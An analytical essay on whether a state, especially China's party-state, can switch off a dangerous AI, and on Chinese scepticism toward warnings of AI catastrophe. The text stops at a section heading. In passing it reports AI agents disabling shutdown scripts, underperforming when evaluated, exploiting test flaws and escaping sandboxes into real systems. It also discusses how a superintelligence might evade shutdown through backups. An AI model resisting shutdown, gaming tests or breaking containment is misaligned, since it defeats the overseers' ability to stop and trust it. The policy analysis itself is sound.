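# State control of AI development and the risk of losing control of AI

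## The claim that a state can switch off a dangerous AI

According to the switch-off argument, a state with authority over machines and people can always stop a dangerous AI, so loss of control is unlikely. Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The argument has defenders in several countries but is most visible in China, where the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) have power over the companies, electricity and networks that an AI would need.

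Lily Kuo reported the Chinese version of this claim in the New York Times on 27 September 2026. Earlier that month, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had called for slower development. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* summarises Kuo's article as saying that many in China found this unfathomable. In this view, if an AI went rogue, the state could simply cut the power, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. The Communist Party can point to its years of policing the internet and to the pandemic, when it locked down entire cities and tracked millions of residents.

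The article includes a remark that the party is hard to convince that something inside a computer is a threat, because the authorities can cut a whole city's electricity in an instant and take away people's phones. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried the remark in Russian without naming the speaker. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), in its digest *NYT*, credited the same thought to the technology journalist Afra Wang, so she is almost certainly the speaker. Wang is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and has a newsletter on AI, Concurrent, which comes up in Sinica Podcast's *Afra Wang on Liangzhu, China's Vibe-Coding Capital* (2026). Her explanation of the party's view doesn't imply that she agrees with it.

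Censorship, lockdown and arrest work on people because people have bodies, addresses and something to lose. Software has none of these, so a state can control it only through the hardware it runs on and the staff who maintain that hardware. Most of the dispute is about how much weaker this indirect control is than the state's control over people.

### What counts as losing control

Specialists have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo, a research organisation, searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no shared definition clear enough to act on. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify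 or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international panel of experts, defines loss of control more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition replaces the last part with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

That change matters a good deal for the switch-off argument. If a government stopped a rogue system by cutting power to half the country for a month, it would still have suffered a loss of control under the 2026 wording, because the recovery was ruinous. The argument therefore has to show that a state could stop such a system with tolerable damage, not just that it could win in the end.

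Loss of control is also a matter of degree. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) pointed out that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Older writing treated control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, but *Signals in the Noise* argues that control can also be lost gradually, through drift and dependency. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a related distinction between "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The switch-off argument is about the active kind, since it assumes an emergency in which someone can identify the system responsible and decide to shut it down. Passive loss of control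 may never produce such an emergency, and a state cannot use a power cut to fix a problem that nobody has recognised.

Misuse, unlike loss of control, is harm done by people who deliberately use AI, including people who govern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a system for designing medicines that researchers easily turned to generating thousands of potential chemical weapons. The software did what its users asked. People normally keep control in an accident too. Something breaks or somebody is careless, but the operators can stop the machine once they notice. In a loss of control, no one is directing the AI and the usual means of stopping it no longer work.

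Misuse, accidents and loss of control can overlap, though. The 2025 panel allowed for systems that undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed them to, so a criminal could misuse a system and then be unable to stop it himself. Arresting him would then achieve little. Accidents can also happen too fast for operators to stop them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes many AI systems, none of them trying to escape, that compete automatically for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before anyone can step in.

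In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They acted outside their operators' control for a time before people regained control. The case therefore counts as a loss of control under the graded definition but not under the strict one.

### Four forms of state control

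State control is a government's power to own, license, direct or stop AI development. These are different powers, and China and the United States do not hold them equally.

Ownership would let a government command an AI developer, but neither China nor the United States owns its leading developers outright. In *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*, Chan (2026) ranks models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, as nearly equal to the American ones. In the United States, Anthropic is preparing to sell its shares to the public.

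Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it releases a model. China has such a system, and most new models for public use there must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests, Chan reports. However, NDTV notes that no law requires tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The United States has no federal licence of this kind. A release licence also does not cover what a model does inside the company before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came out of a test.

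A government can also direct companies that remain privately owned. Chinese regulators told developers in May 2026 to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules. American governments direct companies less. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. When OpenAI suspended the training of its most powerful models in late September 2026, the company itself announced the pause and set the terms for resuming.

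Kuo's article describes emergency orders to cut power, close networks and detain people. The party-state has used comparable powers on cities and on the internet, but its system for AI is still being planned. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, 2026), which is guidance from a standards body, calls for building a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. In the United States, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities in a war or under the threat of one. This power might work against a dangerous AI, but no president has tried using it on one.

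The argument that a state can switch off a dangerous AI depends almost entirely on emergency orders. Licensing and direction support it mainly by helping the state learn early that a dangerous AI exists.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Every AI system runs on physical machines that need electricity, and it acts at a distance only through networks.
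2. People build, house and operate those machines.
3. The state can compel those people, and it can cut off the machines, the electricity and the networks.
4. If an AI became dangerous, the state would find out while there was still time to stop it.
5. Having found out, the rulers would give the order.
6. The order would take effect on every running copy of the system.
7. So the state can always stop a dangerous AI, and loss of control is unlikely.

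Kuo's article and Wang's remark discuss only machines, people and compulsion. They leave steps 4 to 6 unstated, and the conclusion does not follow without them. A government with unlimited control over every power station in the country could still fail to switch off a dangerous AI because nobody told it anything was wrong.

To stop a dangerous AI, a state must therefore detect the danger in time, be willing to act, have the authority to compel a shutdown, and be able to reach every running copy. All four conditions must hold at once, so the chance of success is no higher than the chance of the least likely one.

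The first steps of the argument, that software needs hardware and that people can disconnect hardware, deserve more respect than they sometimes get. Gruetzemacher takes loss of control very seriously, but he agrees with the Chinese sceptics on both points and builds his response plan on them. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Containing the system means denying it these. For the most serious incidents, his plan has governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to everything else that relies on them. This is the same blackout as the one in Kuo's article.

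Political power directly supplies one of the four conditions, authority, because political power is more or less the ability to compel. China meets this condition better than most states, since a party that can confine a city's residents to their homes can also order a data centre to shut down. The other three conditions depend on facts that authority cannot create.

Detection depends on somebody seeing the behaviour and recognising it for what it is. The Chinese framework illustrates the difficulty in a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour. Drawing on industry reports, it describes models that were commanded to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue the task. Other models detected that they were being evaluated, then lowered their performance or concealed what they had done. Even if a government orders every engineer in the country to report such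 behaviour, they can report only what they notice. Speed is another problem, since Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

Rulers' willingness to order a blackout depends on how much harm it would do. Even with the authority to order one, somebody must still decide to do it, probably on incomplete evidence. Gruetzemacher notes that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, and he expects leaders to authorise drastic measures more readily if they know beforehand that the harm will be manageable. The potential harm is also growing. CNA reports that Beijing has pushed since early 2026 to bring AI into all industries, and each industry that comes to rely on AI gives leaders another reason to hesitate, even if their authority is unchanged.

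Whether a state can switch off an AI depends on where the copies are. A government's orders bind people inside its borders, but Chinese developers have made a point of releasing open weights, meaning that they publish a model's parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Beijing cannot cut the power to a server in another country or detain the person running it. Even within China, a blackout may only interrupt an incident. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident, from what he calls threat neutralisation, which removes the cause before power is restored. A hostile system might have left dormant clones on scattered devices, in which case the incident would resume when the power returned.

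The switch-off argument is still correct for a frontier system, a model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, if the system exists in only one guarded data centre, its operators watch it closely, and the economy could do without it tomorrow. But developers build these systems to be useful and widely distributed, and each step towards that end weakens one of these conditions.

### The "checkpoints for intervention" argument

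In philosophy, Swoboda and colleagues have examined a similar argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reconstruct it from popular writing, where the argument is about "humanity" rather than the state. According to this argument, even if a superintelligence one day existed and had goals that conflicted with ours, people would get several chances to stop it first.

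The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, which is that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would rely on humans for energy, chips and data centres and would therefore have reason to preserve them. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they consider a long way off, and it could inflict mass casualties only with access to the right infrastructure. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was himself speaking of an existential risk from AI, though the danger he had in mind was misuse.)

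In the formal reconstruction, people can intervene at five checkpoints: building a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shutting it down if it becomes a threat. Humans can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

That conclusion is too weak to support the switch-off argument, because being able to prevent something does not make it unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues give an example from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in AI development and no leading laboratory joined.

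Their reply splits the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They give up on the later ones. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, and hack into facilities it had not been given access to. It would foresee attempts to shut it down, and could store backups in many places or threaten retaliation. It might also become so embedded in power grids, finance and communications that turning it off would disrupt society. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. But it works only if people can tell when they are about to create something dangerous, and if everyone able to build it cooperates in holding back. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, the tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but misleading results, and commercial pressure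 rewards those who play down the risks.

Much of the reply on the later checkpoints depends on its definition of superintelligence, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Anything that fits this definition will beat any plan a human can write down. A reader who doubts that such an AI is coming has no reason to accept this part of the reply, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks. However, another part of the reply holds even without superintelligence. An AI does not have to scheme its way into the power grid if companies install it there to save money. Ordinary commerce can make a system too expensive to switch off, even if the system is not especially clever.

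The argument is stronger in one respect if it refers to a state instead of "humanity". Humanity cannot act as a single body, but a government can order a pause that competing laboratories would never agree on among themselves. The chatbot delays of 2023 suggest that Chinese companies would comply. However, a government can solve the cooperation problem only for the firms under its control, and its power to order a pause does not help anyone recognise a dangerous system before it exists. Chan's account of Chinese opinion is discouraging on that last point. Policymakers there seem to share the companies' belief that AI is still a long way from improving itself beyond human control, and the companies are trying to speed up. An order to stop would be least disruptive at the early checkpoint, but a government that holds this belief has the least reason to give one then.

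## Why many in China doubt warnings of AI catastrophe

Most people in China's AI industry ignore the possibility that AI could get out of control, according to Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety at Tsinghua University. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish summary of Kuo's New York Times article, also quotes Cai's explanation that people in the industry think AI is still at a very early stage and are focused on opportunity and innovation.

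Writers on Chinese AI have offered at least five explanations for this attitude: confidence in the state, suspicion of American motives, a cultural view of technology as part of nature, a habit of leaving questions about the future to the government, and the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. People who trust the state or think the warnings are a trick have a reason to disbelieve them, but people who leave such questions to the government might fully believe the warnings and still not speak up.

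### Confidence in the state

The party's confidence in its own power is hard to document. Kuo and Afra Wang both describe it, but as observers reporting what they believe officials think.

There is a little more evidence about ordinary people. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a 2026 New York Times article republished by the Malaysian paper The Star, reports that some parents say they are comfortable letting their children use AI toys and teaching tools because the government would not permit the models to produce anything harmful. These parents trust regulators to control what a chatbot tells a child, but this does not show that they believe the government could recapture an AI that had copied itself abroad. They may never have thought about that possibility.

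The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* explains the party's view of its role with the term *shehui guanli*, "managing society". In this view, society is inherently unstable, and the authorities must regulate, monitor and sometimes suppress it to prevent chaos. A party with this view is not complacent about new technology, but it is used to looking for danger in what people do, so it could easily underrate a threat that doesn't come from people.

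The specialists who write China's AI safety guidance seem less sure that the state can control machines. In their latest document, discussed below, they worry about whether operators will still be able to interrupt a running model, which suggests they don't think cutting the power would be enough.

### Suspicion of "fear marketing"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The Chinese state press responded within two days, CNA reports. Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante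 pour détecter les risques* (Hall, Pan and Baptista, Reuters) reports that Chinese researchers also argued that a slowdown would help American companies keep their lead.

Some engineers share the editorial writers' suspicion. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on 13 September. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technologists' forums mostly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. Zhou's (2026) newsletter essay, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, is more detached and treats the whole American debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger and write the rules. Zhou sees interests on both sides,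 including those of the hardware companies that publicly reject the warnings.

Chinese readers have some grounds for suspicion. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang points out in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that Anthropic has also published scenarios for global AI leadership and warned that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. When the same company proposes that everyone slow down, a reader in Beijing can reasonably ask who would be ahead when the slowdown began.

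However, the dates suggest that the proposal to slow down caused more offence than the warning. On 10 September, before Amodei's essay, Global Times told Chinese readers that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and called their concerns chilling. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes the report in English. The attacks came after slowing down had been proposed. Even then, the Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Editorial writers may use any argument that suits them, but this one only works on readers who take loss of control seriously. A person can consistently think that the danger is real and that Anthropic is exploiting it.

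### Culture and recent history

Liang Fang works on AI safety and governance at Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. In Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, another summary of Kuo's article, Liang says that Chinese culture emphasises the unity of heaven and humanity and sees people as an inseparable part of nature. According to Liang, everything comes from nature, including AI, so people regard technology as a companion rather than a destructive force. Hürriyet also cites a Chinese blogger who compares Western fears to *Frankenstein* and says that Chinese culture has no tradition of such stories.

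This explanation is hard to test, and the available evidence counts against it. If old ideas about nature made people in China less afraid of AI, they should influence officials too. But in 2024 a safety framework backed by the Chinese government said that nobody could rule out a future AI becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control, a fear much like the one in *Frankenstein*. Western stories also don't all encourage fear. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, argues that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about a future utopia, such as the novels of Iain M. Banks.

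Recent history explains this doubt better than philosophy does. China has modernised so fast that many people are used to drastic change and associate it with a better life. The Star quotes Afra Wang on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Her grandmother now shops on her phone, and delivery drones fly above her apartment. The Ideas Letter goes further back, describing how science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

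Experience like this would make almost anyone hopeful about technology in general, but it is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI. The grandmother's clock, phone and drones all did what somebody wanted them to do, so she cannot judge from forty years of improvement how likely a future machine is to do something nobody wants.

### Who settles questions about the future

At the end of April 2026, Afra Wang joined a group of AI writers and researchers on a nine-day tour that visited almost every major AI laboratory in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The researchers she met concentrated intensely on the technology and, unlike many of their counterparts in Silicon Valley, did not seem to think they were responsible for the fate of humanity. When the visitors asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, one researcher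 after another gave the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace themselves.

Her essay *Mandate of AI* explains this as an unwritten social contract. In China the state defines the future, whereas in Silicon Valley the industry does. Chinese AI companies are one of the state's instruments, and the state decides the purpose of what they build. What AI will do to jobs, equality and human meaning is therefore a question for the state and for the universities and institutes it funds.

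Chinese ideas about AI may fit this arrangement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine it arriving suddenly, through software that improves itself. A factory robot looks like a tool that somebody owns, and is easier to fit into a government plan than self-improving software.

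Yaqiu Wang attributes the same silence to fear of the authorities. Chinese founders know what happened to Jack Ma, who disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of Manus, an AI company that Meta was trying to buy, from leaving the country. Under those conditions, nobody can tell whether researchers stay silent out of modesty or caution. Afra Wang partly concedes this when she calls their stock answer the wisdom of knowing what not to say in front of Westerners who might write it down.

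People at AI companies do speak about some of these matters. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have said publicly that they are working towards AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). These statements are about goals and engineering, not what the government should do. Liu's blog post is a clearer exception because it is openly about what kind of society AI will produce. But Liu cut short his description of a communist future, saying he was worried about getting it past the censors.

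### Whether Chinese models are too weak to frighten anyone

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another explanation at the company's conference in Shanghai on 17 September, as reported in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and perhaps they can perceive risks that Chinese companies cannot. Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up, he said, until they "could also feel the risks". In the transcript that Huawei released on 5 October, reported in 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), he added that they might then come to feel the same way as the Americans.

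Others accept the premise, including an Oxford researcher, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). Afra Wang found that almost nobody in the Chinese laboratories saw themselves as nearly equal to Silicon Valley, and she cites a rough estimate by the research group Epoch that the United States is about seven months ahead.

If Xu meant that Chinese models could not yet misbehave in these ways, he was already wrong. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox (a closed test environment) belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute. CNA reports the incident, and The Korea Times credits an American company, Frontier Security, with a similar finding about the same model. Xu could still be right about degree, because finding a loophole in a test environment is less serious than breaking into another company. But a seven-month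 lag would only postpone such a break-in until about the following spring.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington, suggests in Thompson's article that the lag also affects attitudes because Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They think they can rely on American work on security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend), so they would have little reason to worry about these problems even if they understood them perfectly. The government may respond to the lag too. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending partly on how China sees its own technological position.

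Xu's advice is harder to defend than his observation. A company that accelerates until it notices a danger will have only the safeguards it built before then. Huawei also sells the computing equipment that faster development would require, although Xu said it already cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys regularly find that people in China are far more positive about AI than people in the United States. In a 47-country survey that KPMG published in 2025, 69% of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The gap is even wider in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, where more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans see AI as more beneficial than harmful, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*.

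Both questions ask for a verdict on AI as a whole, so the answers don't reveal how likely respondents think it is that people will lose control of AI. A woman in Wuhan who thinks that AI will almost certainly improve her parents' medical care, and has perhaps a one in twenty chance of escaping human control one day, could tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the risks. An American who expects to lose his job to AI, but thinks it will never escape human control, could say the opposite.

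Americans' pessimism about AI seems to be mostly about things other than loss of control. Asterisk lists data centres that worsen climate change, disinformation and deepfakes, AI companions and, above all, lost jobs. The gap between 69% and 35% could therefore exist even if Chinese and Americans thought loss of control equally likely.

People also answer poll questions with the AI they know in mind. In China that means driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, chatbots that save patients from queuing at the hospital, and assistants inside map and shopping apps. Most of the leading models are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the New York Times that people find these services interesting and useful, and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. A poll about such products is very weak evidence of whether people believe the switch-off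 argument.

### Censorship and hidden fear

Yaqiu Wang argues against taking Chinese enthusiasm for AI at face value. Censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and others warning that creative work would get worse as AI spreads. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later opposed a planned national online identification system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The Star reports that censors have also deleted posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

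Wang considers the lack of independent organisations as important as the missing posts. In the United States, unions, digital rights groups, environmental campaigners and the parents of harmed children turn private complaints about AI into lawsuits and political pressure. The Chinese government has crushed such independent groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers. A court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, and people can still complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they have almost no way to organise.

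Her argument makes public calm weaker evidence of what people privately believe, but it does not show that they secretly fear rogue AI. Her examples concern surveillance, jobs and government policy, and state newspapers have printed warnings of human extinction. Chinese citizens cannot, however, build a movement around such warnings that might press the government to change course.

Asterisk makes a different objection, that optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and someone who remembers them may rush to learn the newest AI tools because she is afraid of being left behind. An outside observer would count her as an enthusiast. Liu Shengyu, for example, specialises in writing the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to do it as well as he does within six months or a year.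 He keeps working on AI anyway, because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped. He fears losing his craft and living in a world where a few companies own the best AI. Even if surveys miss a good deal of fear, that fear may not be about losing control of AI.

### What officials say about loss of control

Chinese officials talk fairly often about losing control of AI, though they avoid the word "doom". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told an American audience that nobody in China talks about AI doom, 凤凰网 reports. Earlier in 2026 Xi Jinping told a meeting of party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman who complained of fearmongering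 on 14 September, said the next day that countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He seems to have objected to the Americans' motives while accepting much of their description of the risk.

The fullest official statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee prepares under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The framework has become steadily more concrete over its three editions. The 2024 edition treated loss of control as a distant possibility that nobody could rule out. The 2025 edition added that, after a sudden leap in intelligence, an AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

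The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend", in which models learn and optimise autonomously and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. Anthropic's researchers have a similar concern, which is hard to reconcile with the belief among Chinese companies and policymakers that self-improvement beyond human control is a long way off.

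The committee also describes past incidents in which models disabled a shutdown script, exploited flaws in their test environment to get better scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. It says such behaviour creates new problems for controlling a model's operation, interrupting it and trusting safety tests. Elsewhere, the committee lists human survival among the things developers and regulators must protect, and proposes work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

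The framework does not call for slower AI development. The committee names promoting innovation as the first priority and lists escape from human control under secondary risks, which arise from AI's wider effects on society. Specialists' worries also may not reach the leaders who would have to act on them. But the document does show that official China doesn't dismiss loss of control as a Western fantasy. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

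### What the state security minister fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranks the risks differently. On 13 September, the day before the new framework appeared, he published an essay on AI in a magazine for internet officials. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction and that its top concern is social stability. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen put political security first, which is a narrower concern than social stability. He wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism, threatening China's political system and ideology.

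He went on to list:

- cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as his examples
- espionage and leaks
- a foreign monopoly on advanced technology
- strain on the way the state governs society
- changes in warfare

In nearly every case the danger comes from people: propagandists, hackers, spies, rival governments, armies. Chen also discusses AI agents, in a passage that 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces, but he objects that outsiders could control them remotely and that they leak users' data. He comes closest to describing a threat that doesn't come from people in his remarks on the governance of society, which mention opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The first remedy he proposes is to uphold the party's overall leadership.

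Chen's job as security minister is to look for enemies, so his list reflects his office as well as his beliefs. His ministry has also paid some attention to autonomous AI. Four days after the essay, China News Service (中新网) ran *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), a story with details from the ministry. Its headline describes an AI that "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum". Still, when Chen ranked the dangers of AI for other officials, he put a threat to the party's rule first and did not include loss of control.

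### What officials mean by "controllable"

Guo told reporters on 15 September that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. In writing about technology, it often appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable", which means that China can make and maintain something without depending on a foreign supplier who might cut it off. Rules on generative AI also assert political authority. Yaqiu Wang notes that they require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", and she thinks ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety.

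Since 2024, officials have paid more attention to a technical meaning, which is whether an operator can direct and stop a running system. CNA traces part of this change. The May 2026 policy on AI agents names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In version 3.0 of the framework, the committee applies "controllability" to a model's operation and pairs it with "interruptibility".

The older meanings of "controllable" are still in use. The same framework lists foreign export controls among the security risks to AI, and Chen wants more research on Chinese chips and development software. A model built entirely from Chinese parts that never says anything forbidden about Tiananmen would be controllable in both of the older senses, but it could still disable its own shutdown script.

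### Which explanations hold up

Suspicion of American motives is the explanation with the most direct evidence, which comes from editorials, a ministry spokesman and a DeepSeek researcher with many supporters. But it explains hostility to a slowdown better than it explains disbelief in the danger. Afra Wang's division of labour fits the fact that Chinese officials discuss loss of control more openly than Chinese companies do, which the other explanations do not easily account for. The claim about Chinese culture is the weakest, because the memory of rapid modernisation explains the same optimism without ancient philosophy.

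Confidence in the state is a plausible explanation, but the evidence cannot distinguish it from fear of the state. Someone who trusts the party to handle AI and someone afraid to question the party would both tell an interviewer that the government has AI under control. Researchers would need to ask people anonymously how likely loss of control is and whether their government could stop it, and the answers would still depend on whether respondents believed they were anonymous.

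If Chinese models caught up with American ones, Chinese developers would have more first-hand experience of the risks, so Xu's explanation predicts that they would worry more. A slowdown would also no longer keep China in second place, so suspicion of American motives would be much weaker. Both explanations therefore predict that doubts would fade once China caught up, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell which was right.

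## The distraction claim in other countries, and tests of it

Chinese newspapers and some people in other countries suspect the motives behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Donald Trump dismisses these warnings, and so do some of the technology industry's fiercest Western critics, who agree with him on little else. Many of these people make the distraction claim, which is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms or serves a hidden interest.

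### The Trump administration

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator's *Read* uses to introduce its transcript. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, in a rebuke to European governments. But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his assurance that he did not want all concerns about safety to "go out the window". His complaint was about other governments' priorities, and it could be right even if the dangers are real.

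Trump dismissed warnings about losing control of AI. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). In Ireland, he told reporters that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September, he called warnings of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*.

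The administration argues that whichever country leads in AI will be richer and stronger than the rest, and that American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. It also argues that new rules would add little because the government can already prosecute or regulate a company that does something dangerous. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China, and that he would rather see technology companies take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the companies didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that he supported their decision if their unreleased models were that frightening.

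This is a reasonable argument against rules that bind only American companies, but it is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which included international cooperation. It also assumes that the country with the most powerful AI will control it, when the warnings are that it might not.

Trump's posts also contain an American version of the switch-off argument. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and that one of the more advanced models was temporarily banned. The American government clearly has power over the company, but authority is only one of the four conditions for stopping a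 dangerous AI.

Each side also thinks a slowdown would help the other. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, while Chinese state newspapers called Amodei's plan a way to preserve American dominance. Neither complaint bears on how dangerous the technology is, but both could be right. Trump's was about restrictions on American companies, and the newspapers' was about a coordinated slowdown that might preserve the American lead.

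### Critics who put present harms first

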